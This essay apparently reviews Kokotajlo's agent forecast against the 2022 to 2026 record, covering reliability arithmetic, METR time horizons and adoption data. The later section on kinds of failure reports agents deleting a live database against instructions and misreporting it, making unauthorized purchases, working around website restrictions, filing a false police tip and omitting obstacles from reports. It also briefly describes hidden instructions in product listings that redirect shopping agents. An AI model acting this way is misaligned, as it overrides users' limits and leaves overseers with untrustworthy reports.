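Kokotajlo had given this date to his critic in the December 2022 exchange. Perplexity's November 2024 product is the best evidence in his favour. An American subscriber could describe a USB stick and order one from the results with a saved card. But the user had to choose which one, and the feature covered only some shops. The closest match to the general assistant he had forecast was Anthropic's test version, which only developers could use and which completed about one OSWorld task in seven.

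He was therefore wrong, though not by much. Operator could make a supervised purchase within weeks of the end of 2024, but the egg incident shows that it did not yet "work fine" in early 2025. Agents still did not work fine at Amazon in 2026, since stores can block them by legal or technical means. The essay's date of 2026 for generally successful assistants has held up better than the date he gave in the argument.

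His critic had doubted that an agent could handle a standing order to buy a new laptop whenever a good enough one came out. Amazon introduced something similar in form in November 2025. A customer can name a product and a target price, and Amazon's assistant buys it automatically if the price falls that far. But the customer has already made every decision that needs judgment, and the assistant only has to compare two prices, which a program from the 1990s could do. In the critic's example, the agent would have to decide what counts as good value and whether the improvement is worth the money.

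### A website from a description

GPT-3 could write simple web pages before Kokotajlo published the forecast. In July 2020 the programmer Sharif Shameem showed it turning short descriptions into working page layouts. In a more famous demonstration, at the launch of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, OpenAI's Greg Brockman photographed a notebook sketch of a joke website and the model wrote the code for it.

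Products followed within about a year. From late 2023, Vercel's v0 generated parts of web pages. In March 2024 the website company Wix released a builder that produces a complete site, with text and pictures, from the user's answers in a chat. Bolt and Lovable, both from late 2024, write the code for a whole application and put it online when the user presses a button. By November 2025 Lovable had nearly eight million users. Many had probably tried it only once, but people who couldn't program could clearly use it.

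These tools start from a description, but Kokotajlo's request also included "access to my files". Coding agents added that access. From February 2025, programmers could let Claude Code work in a folder, and from January 2026, Claude Cowork offered much the same to other people.

Given a folder with a professor's CV, 40 papers, a photograph and some course outlines, an agent can extract the list of publications, write a short biography, create the pages and open them in a browser to check the layout. It may produce a presentable site in a few minutes without further help. Current models are well suited to this because nearly all of it is reading documents and writing code. GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort in *OSWorld 2.0* on code, files and direct connections, even though the benchmark is about using graphical programs.

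The professor still has to check the result. The CV may be three years old, or include a home address. The list of publications might present a draft under review as a published paper, and the publisher may not allow the final PDF on a personal site. Checking the layout won't reveal these problems, and the agent can't resolve some of them from the files. The professor also has to choose and pay for a web address, or log in to the university's server.

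An agent with access to files can expose private information in them, a risk that doesn't arise when it is given only a description. In one safety check in *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent uploaded a software project but included a file containing a secret key. An agent that publishes a professor's folder could similarly expose a list of students' marks.

Sites that store visitors' data need more care. In 2025 a security researcher examined 1,645 applications built with Lovable and found that 170 exposed information such as names and email addresses to anyone who knew how to request it. This errand avoids the problem because a professor's site usually has no database. The owner of a shop or a booking system would need someone who could test its security.

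The website errand worked in demonstrations by 2023 and in products for ordinary people during 2024. The version that starts from the user's own files was practical for programmers in 2025 and for most other people in 2026.

### Ability, risk and access

Shopping took longer than building a website partly because agents were poor at using screens. Until early 2025 that weakness was enough of an obstacle by itself, since a system that fails at six out of seven short screen tasks can't reliably get through a checkout. It hardly affected writing a web page, which needs no clicking. By 2026 lack of ability was no longer the main obstacle to buying a named product, although the guessing and skipped checks reported in *OSWorld 2.0* would still matter for a complicated order.

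The risk of a wrong purchase has fallen more slowly, because it depends on more than the agent's accuracy. The professor can preview a new website for free and easily edit any mistakes, but a purchase needs confirmation at the moment of payment, so the user has to be there. Shopping agents also read pages written by strangers, and a dishonest seller can hide instructions in a listing to make the agent buy something else. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that this kind of attack was unlikely to ever be fully solved.

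A shopping agent also needs access to stores, a problem that better models don't solve. If Amazon blocks an agent, it can't shop there however well it scores on OSWorld, and Amazon may have more reason to block a more capable agent. The forecast doesn't mention this obstacle. An agent building a website rarely faces it, because hosting companies want new customers.

The results of Instant Checkout suggest another cause, which is that an agent saves the user very little time by taking over the payment. Walmart's customers bought less through Instant Checkout, even though it involved no clicking around a page, the shops had agreed to it, and the user approved each order. A person with a saved card can pay for a USB stick in under a minute. Reading the reviews of 40 USB sticks takes much longer, and people have been quick to delegate that.

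## Reliability: why usually succeeding is not enough

Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 it would be easy to build a bureaucracy that did impressive things, but that on most jobs nobody could yet "get it to do OK all the time." He didn't say what success rate "all the time" meant, and small differences in that rate matter a lot. An assistant that buys the right USB stick nine times out of ten makes a good demonstration, but an office that used it once every working day would get about two wrong orders a month.

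### How small errors add up

Imagine a job of 100 steps in which a single wrong step ruins the result. If each step goes right with probability p, whatever happened before it, the chance of finishing n steps is

```
P(success) = pⁿ

0.99¹⁰⁰   = 0.37
0.999¹⁰⁰  = 0.90
0.9999¹⁰⁰ = 0.99
```

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will fail most 100-step jobs. To finish 99 percent of them, it can make only about one error in every 10,000 steps.

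Like LeCun's calculation about tokens, this one ignores the agent's ability to fix its errors. If the agent still makes an error in 1 step in 100 but catches and fixes nine errors in ten, only 1 step in 1,000 leaves an error unfixed. Its chance of finishing a 100-step job then rises from 37 to 90 percent.

A coding agent gets this kind of second chance whenever a test fails. A shopping agent that misreads a price usually gets no signal of its mistake, and once it has paid, fixing the mistake means returning the item. The same model can therefore be far more reliable at one job than at another.

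Errors also aren't independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of a system's parts, because agents that run on the same model tend to fail together. Say a smart buyer gets 10 percent of its orders wrong, and a checking function misses 10 percent of wrong orders when tested separately. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall error rate of 1 percent. But a confusing product page that misleads the buyer will probably mislead the checker too, so the true rate could be close to 10 percent.

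### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied this arithmetic to the length of a task instead of its number of steps. He proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of the work, where the minutes are those a skilled person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so under Ord's model every agent has a half-life: the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Calling that length T50, the chance of completing a task of length t is

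```
P(success) = (1/2)^(t / T50)
```

For an agent with a half-life of ten hours, the formula gives these limits:

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

Beyond a 90 percent success rate, each tenfold cut in the allowed failure rate makes the longest task an agent can do roughly ten times shorter. If the model is right, an agent that can do a long day's skilled work in a demonstration may still be too unreliable for a ten-minute task that must succeed 99 times in 100.

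Ord tested the idea against METR's data and found a reasonable fit. He also noticed that the people in the same data did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict, perhaps because they corrected more of their earlier mistakes.

### Timing the tasks

METR calls T50 the 50 percent time horizon, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR first pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The typical time of their successful attempts becomes the length of the task. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

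An agent then makes six attempts at every task. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a pass by exploiting the scoring, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100 percent on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^b)
```

The exponent b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80 percent success rate.

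A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person ten hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

The curve has a parameter that the constant-hazard model lacks, so we can use it to find where that model goes wrong. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, which are enough to determine the whole curve.

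| Chance of success | Task length under a constant hazard | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 10% | 7.6 hours | 34 hours |

The top and bottom rows are extrapolations, so their exact values are unreliable. But GPT-5 was clearly less dependable on short tasks than a constant hazard rate implies, and probably more likely to succeed on very long ones.

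Tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for a model. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent may fail every attempt at a 20-minute task if the task depends on a skill the agent lacks. Another attempt can help only on the tasks with mixed results, and only if somebody can tell which attempt was right.

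### From seconds to hours

METR's estimates have grown enormously since GPT-2:

| Release | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | under 1 second |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 4 minutes | 29 seconds |
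| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour |

The figures for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6 come from an enlarged collection of tasks, and the rest come from the original one. Using the enlarged collection makes only a modest difference. For example, it raises the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes.

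METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's enlarged collection gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

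Agents have therefore become much more reliable at tasks of any given length. GPT-4 could do half-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability, and three years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks about a hundred times longer with the same reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, with help from better reasoning and tool use. The simplest calculation of reliability leaves out this ability to correct mistakes.

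The improvement has been uneven, however. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled while the 80 percent horizon rose by two minutes. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 50 percent horizon would be about three times its 80 percent horizon. The ratio was more than five for GPT-5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers the two trends very similar over the whole period, but anyone who followed only the 50 percent figures in late 2025 would have overestimated how much an agent could do unsupervised.

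Kokotajlo's later forecast, *AI 2027*, seems to have made that mistake. When METR published its GPT-5 results, a reader pointed out under tdo's post that the scenario's fastest curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The actual horizon was about half an hour.

### What the horizons leave out

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to build and to time. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, but only to 31. The newest models can do most of these. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the estimate literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its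 chart in May, it warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable.

The human timings are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data to include failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. This raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because a task that many experts fail is harder than the average successful time indicates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR hired stronger people for its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

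Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for tasks that take a person about 2 to 30 minutes, the time needed has almost no bearing on how hard the task is for an AI. A small improvement can therefore move a model's time horizon from one end of this range to the other, but raising it further takes much more improvement. Most of the 80 percent horizons in 2025 were between 15 and 32 minutes, which could partly explain why they seemed to stall.

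METR's March 2026 check of its assumptions suggests that the published 80 percent horizons may be around 20 percent too short, although the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to 50 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result, because even a perfect agent would score only 99 percent if 1 task in 100 were broken.

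The bigger question is how well the horizons apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and results that a program can score. Real jobs often have neither, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. An employee also knows things about the company that aren't in the request. METR likens its timings to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who would take longer than the person who normally does the job.

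OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examined how the company used coding agents in its own research. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents, without human help, finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex jobs on the code that runs finished models.

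Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such figures to estimate 80 percent horizons for real research work. His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He contrasts these with a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That figure extrapolates from METR's results using a general index of model ability, so part of the gap may be an error in the extrapolation.

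Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of all tasks have no solution, no agent can have an 80 percent horizon of any length. But an employee who gives an agent an impossible task still has to deal with the failure, so the low figures may be a better measure of what it is like to use these agents than of the agents' ability.

METR has begun to add longer and messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave the first results on 20 November. One task was to design new tests of AI models, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They still improved exponentially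 on tasks that a program can check.

### Succeeding every time

An agent that completes 80 percent of its tasks may complete the same 80 out of 100 every time and always fail the other 20, or it may have an 80 percent chance of completing each task. These would be very different products, but a benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish them.

In 2024 Shunyu Yao, the lead author of the ReAct paper, and his colleagues at the company Sierra introduced a measure that can. They called it pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. Researchers had long used the more forgiving pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the agent succeeds at a particular task with probability p, then

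```
pass^k = average of pᵏ over all tasks
pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all tasks
```

| | One attempt | All of five attempts | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 33% | 99.97% |

Agent B is better for writing code if a test can pick out the attempt that worked. Agent A is better for customer service, where each customer gets one attempt, provided the company knows which 20 kinds of request to send to a person.

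Yao's group measured pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts, on τ-bench, where an agent talks to simulated customers and changes their orders or flights according to a company's rules. GPT-4o handled about 61 percent of an online shop's requests when it tried each one once, but fewer than 25 percent in all eight of eight attempts. If every request had been equally hard, it would have handled only 0.61⁸, or 2 percent, all eight times, so it succeeded reliably on some requests and only about half the time on others.

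This is good evidence for the reliability claim in Kokotajlo's forecast, and it comes from the year the claim was about. In 2024 a company could connect GPT-4o to its order system and have it handle most customers competently, but the company couldn't count on it to get the same request right every time.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Since then models have become far more capable, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether they had also become more reliable. The Princeton researchers borrowed their definitions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries that can't tolerate many failures, and turned them into twelve measures in four groups:

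| Dimension | What it asks | How the study measured it | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Five runs of every task, comparing results, actions and costs | Still low |
| Robustness | Do small disturbances upset it? | Reworded requests, renamed data fields, and tools that fail 20 percent of the time | Good with faulty tools, uneven with reworded requests |
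| Predictability | Does it know when it has probably failed? | The agent rates its own confidence after each task | Confidence is closer to the truth on average, but often a poor guide to which tasks failed |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Another model reads the record of each run | Fewer violations in recent models |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and the middle of 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline requests in τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 because an earlier review had found errors in them.

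Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents often failed to repeat a success. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely. Some models coped well when a tool failed but did worse when a customer reworded a request.

Recent models, particularly Claude, came closer to being right 80 percent of the time when they reported 80 percent confidence. But a user who wants to check only the doubtful answers needs the model to report lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. On GAIA this ability hadn't noticeably improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse.

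The finding of small gains depends partly on the formulas. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency of outcome on that task is

```
consistency = (2p − 1)²
```

Agent A scores 1 on every task, while an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. A weak model that succeeds one time in ten scores 0.64, the same as a strong one that fails one time in ten. If the weak model's success rate rises to 50 percent, its score falls to zero. Models improving at hard tasks have to pass through this middle range, where their results are least consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggested that large models know more ways to solve a problem. Some of the small models may instead have been consistent because they failed every time.

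Results also make up only a third of the combined consistency score. The rest depends on whether an agent follows similar steps and spends similar amounts on each run. A bank that audits its agents might care about the steps, but someone buying a USB stick doesn't care which shop the agent visits first. The researchers acknowledge that such measures don't suit every use, and publish each one separately.

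This explains much of the apparent conflict with METR, which credits its rising horizons to better reliability. METR measures how often an agent succeeds on tasks of a given length, while the Princeton overall score tries to measure something separate from success, so both can be right. An office that keeps giving an agent the same easy errands should have seen far fewer failures by 2026, but one that gives each new model the hardest work it can sometimes manage will keep getting unpredictable results.

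The study is also limited by its use of one scaffold per benchmark and only 26 airline requests. It doesn't cover GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for the latest generation.

The most useful advice from Rabanser and colleagues is that the required reliability should depend on who checks the work. They argue that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. A customer service agent has no such reviewer, so a 90 percent success rate that would be welcome in a coding assistant might be unacceptable. Kokotajlo's critic made nearly the same distinction in 2022, between a spam filter and a program that orders a factory's materials.

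### A million steps without an error

If a model isn't reliable enough, a developer can try to compensate with the structure around it. The most striking success is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues in November 2025. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

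Each move went to a fresh call of a small, cheap OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The code repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then made that move. It also threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

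If a single call is right with probability p, and all its errors point to the same wrong move, the chance that the right move gets k votes ahead first is

```
P(right move wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)
```

A model that makes 1 error in 500 calls has effectively no chance of finishing a million moves without voting. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the error rate per move drops to about 1 in 124 million, and the chance of finishing the entire puzzle rises to about 99 percent. This takes only a little over three calls per move. The necessary lead grows very slowly as the puzzle gets longer.

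This fits the definition of a bureaucracy in Kokotajlo's footnote, and it turned an unreliable model into a reliable system. But it worked because of properties that few jobs have. Somebody already knew how to divide the puzzle, which Wentworth considered the hard part. Every position has one right move, so the code can count identical answers. The position fits into a short prompt, and choosing a move doesn't require knowing how the earlier ones were chosen.

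Voting also works only if errors are mostly independent. For the USB order, the code could ask a model for the price ten times, but a page that misleads the model once will probably mislead it all ten times, and the wrong price will win the vote. Pan and colleagues' warning about models that fail together applies here. Using different models might help, as might a different source of information, such as the price that the shop sends through a direct connection.

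The same idea still works for small parts of larger jobs. An accounts department could use several model calls to read the total from each invoice, and send the invoice to a person if the answers differ. Voting on a website design would be harder, since ten good designs would all be different.

### The kinds of failure

Kokotajlo expected the bureaucracies he predicted for 2024 to fail by producing gibberish or doing something blatantly stupid, which their makers would notice and correct. Since his prediction, agents have made many errors of this sort, such as AutoGPT's duplicate files. They have also competently carried out actions that somebody had forbidden, and failed without reporting it.

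In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had deleted the data and that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it himself. Earlier in the project, the agent had also filled a database with invented people.

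Rabanser and colleagues mention this case alongside Operator's unauthorized purchase of eggs. Both failures could happen without the model being confused. The Replit agent wrote a valid command that worked. Lemkin could see the deletion only after it had happened. If he had believed the false statement about restoring the data, the loss could have become permanent.

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, which help show what the forecast missed. Misreading a price is a failure of a component, and repeating the same search is a failure in the agent's loop. Deleting a database against instructions is a failure of conduct, because the agent exceeds its permissions. The fourth level covers failures of a network of agents or of the people supervising it, such as errors that multiply in badly organised teams. The stupid mistakes described in the forecast mostly belong to the first two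 levels.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

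These failures come from the same persistence that makes an agent useful. An agent that gives up at the first error message completes very few tasks, and training rewards agents for finding another way. A model that has learned to get past obstacles can mistake a deliberate restriction for a technical fault. Kokotajlo's essay doesn't discuss this kind of error, which becomes more likely as an agent gets better at its job.

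The errors were also not always easy to see. In one case from July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website while Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, was testing the model. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

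In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, so a user would receive a report that looked complete. If a professor's agent couldn't open the latest CV and built the website from an old one without saying so, the site would look fine until a colleague noticed the missing publications.

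A failure of this kind can do more harm than gibberish, because nobody knows to look for it. An error can be repaired only if somebody notices it, and here the agent withholds the information a person would need to notice it.

None of these cases shows how often such incidents happen. Pan and colleagues recommend using incident reports to learn about causes, but not to estimate rates unless the reports also state how many tasks the agents performed. The Princeton results suggest that recent models break rules less often, at least when serving simulated airline customers. The most common violation in those tests was a wrong charge or refund. But each agent now does far more work with wider permissions, so the number of incidents can rise while the rate falls.

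Kokotajlo was right that developers would respond to the failures they noticed. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. Replit separated the databases its agents experiment on from those its customers rely on, which is the stronger remedy because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Pan and colleagues advise companies to describe an agent's duties as carefully as they would for a junior employee, and to give it no more access than they would give untrusted software.

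## The forecast's dates against the record

Kokotajlo gave each stage of his story a year. In the verdicts below, "early" means an event happened before its predicted year, "late" means it happened after, and "not observed" means it hadn't happened by the start of December 2026. Several of his claims combine two events, and each event gets its own verdict.

### 2022 and 2023: libraries, money and apps

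The first libraries appeared in the autumn of 2022, as forecast. Hobbyists and researchers built some bureaucracies in 2020 and 2021, earlier than forecast.

Kokotajlo also expected the products of 2022 to be of little use. The main exception was GitHub's code-suggestion tool Copilot, on sale from June 2022, though in its original form it was hardly a bureaucracy. That December, his critic asked whether anyone had better evidence for Copilot than programmers' own reports. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* has since described three trials in which companies gave a random subset of their developers an assistant of this kind. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error is 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent.

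The forecast for 2023 was that investors would fund many apps, most of which would not work. The funding came that year as predicted, although much of it went to companies that build models rather than apps. According to Stanford University's AI Index, investment in generative AI companies reached $25.2 billion in 2023, about eight times the 2022 figure.

Whether most apps failed is harder to establish. In September 2023 Sequoia Capital reported that in the median generative AI app, only 14 percent of a month's users opened it on a given day, compared with 60 to 65 percent for the best consumer apps. That measures habit more than quality, because even a good app for writing CVs may get one visit a year from each user. OpenAI closed ChatGPT's plugins in the spring of 2024, after about a year. Adept, a start-up building a model to operate ordinary software, raised $350 million in March 2023,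 and by June 2024 its founders had left for Amazon. This evidence fits the forecast well, though it doesn't establish a survival rate. Copilot, which had more than a million paying users by October 2023, fits the exception the forecast allowed for.

### 2024: did the hype fade?

The first half of the claim for 2024, that some of the failed apps would start to work, came true on time. Cursor, a code editor built around language models, launched in 2023 and reached about $100 million in annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) around the start of 2025. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of the company's customer service chats in the assistant's first month. Klarna's chief executive admitted in 2025 that the cost-cutting had hurt quality, and the company began hiring people for the work again.

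Agents that worked alone did much worse. Cognition introduced Devin as an AI software engineer in March 2024. Researchers at the company Answer.AI tried it on 20 tasks and reported in January 2025 that it had succeeded at three, failed at 14 and given inconclusive results on the rest. Their test is a good indication of how agents performed in the year when Kokotajlo expected bureaucracies to be impressive but undependable.

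The second half of the claim was that the hype would fade, and the record differs for chatbots and agents. Kokotajlo thought chatbots would already have captured most of their potential users by 2024, but ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024.

Interest in agents faded as predicted, but the decline began a year early. Excitement about AutoGPT had mostly passed by August 2023. The dedicated assistant devices of 2024 then further damaged the reputation of agents. Humane's AI Pin, which clipped to a shirt and cost $699 plus a monthly subscription, went on sale in April. According to *The Verge*, customers returned more pins between May and August than they bought. Humane sold most of its assets to HP in February 2025, and the pins stopped working at the end of that month. Their failure is ambiguous evidence about agents, because reviewers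 also complained about the battery, the heat and the projected display.

The lull in hype was short. In October 2024 Anthropic released its computer-use agent, and the research firm Gartner put "agentic AI" at the top of its list of technology trends for 2025. Kokotajlo predicted that hype wouldn't start to grow again until 2026, so the revival also came early.

### 2025: agents that people paid for

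The forecast's main development for 2025 was running models longer before they answered. This came slightly early, with o1 in September 2024. The Diplomacy milestone had come three years early. The forecast predicted that assistants would succeed only in 2026.

Programming agents began to sell before that. The AI Futures Project quotes Anthropic's September 2025 statement that Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, with usage up more than tenfold in three months. Anthropic later put the annual rate at $1 billion for November and $2.5 billion for February 2026. The growth surprised forecasters, who in a survey about 2025 underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Sales of research agents are harder to track because OpenAI sold deep research as part of its ChatGPT subscriptions.

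Traces of AI also appeared in public code. GitHub projects usually accept changes through pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they are added. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for signs of AI authorship in pull requests to the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. It found none in the first three months of 2024, but by the end of the study at least 17 percent of pull requests had them. The real share is higher, since AI tools don't have to leave a trace.

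Sales and traces don't show that the tools saved time. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They knew their projects very well and used tools from before Claude Code's growth, so the result may not apply to other programmers or to later in the year.

Opinions of 2025 depended a lot on what people wanted from an agent. Hyperdimensional's *Dice in the Air*, by a writer who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, describes models as mostly a curiosity in December 2024 and OpenAI's o3 as a necessity for that work a few months later. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, concluded that "agents didn't turn out to be reliable". Both can be right, because someone who reads every draft can get a lot out of an unreliable research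 assistant.

Most companies were still trying agents out. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, 23 percent of respondents said their organisation was expanding the use of an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said theirs was experimenting. S&P Global found that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects that year, up from 17 percent a year earlier. The S&P figures cover AI projects of every kind, so they don't show how many firms dropped agents.

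### 2026: twice as many code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-run evidence about one company. The researchers followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within 12 months.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Very little changed when the goal was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, then kept rising for months. By the end, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes, with the steepest rise after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

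The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat.

AI's share of the doubling is less certain. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months, the gain attributable to AI fell to 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave gains of between 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also couldn't attribute the gain to any particular model, because when they tested a fictitious release in August 2025, a month with no real one, their method found an effect as large as for the real releases.

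The gain also had drawbacks. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or about $19 for each pull request. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Output rose by 44 percent in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12 percent in older ones. The company had unlimited AI budgets and enthusiastic managers, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper limit than an average.

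Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied a much broader group of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and tracked the effect from lines of code to finished software. With all three generations of tool (code suggestions, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone), developers wrote about 17 times as many lines. They made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of related changes), but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

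Their explanation is that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. Somebody has to decide what to build, review it and prepare it for users, and extra code does little to replace that work. Their estimate of how poorly the two substitute (an elasticity of 0.25) gives this formula for one stage of production, if the human effort at that stage stays the same:

```
gain = [ s × A⁻³ + (1 − s) ]^(−1/3)

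A = factor by which the earlier stage's output rises
s = percentage rise at this stage from
    the first 1 percent rise at the earlier stage
```

If s is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. A company can therefore use an agent that is very good at programming and still ship only a little more.

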